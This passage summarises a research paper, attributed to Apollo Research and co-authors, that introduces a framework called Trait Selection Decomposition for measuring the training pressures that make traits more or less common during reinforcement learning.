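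Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for separating such causes. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and its creators tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Most of the debate about why traits spread still rests on qualitative arguments, and they want measurements for comparing and testing those arguments. With reliable measurements, developers could also identify which part of the training to change.
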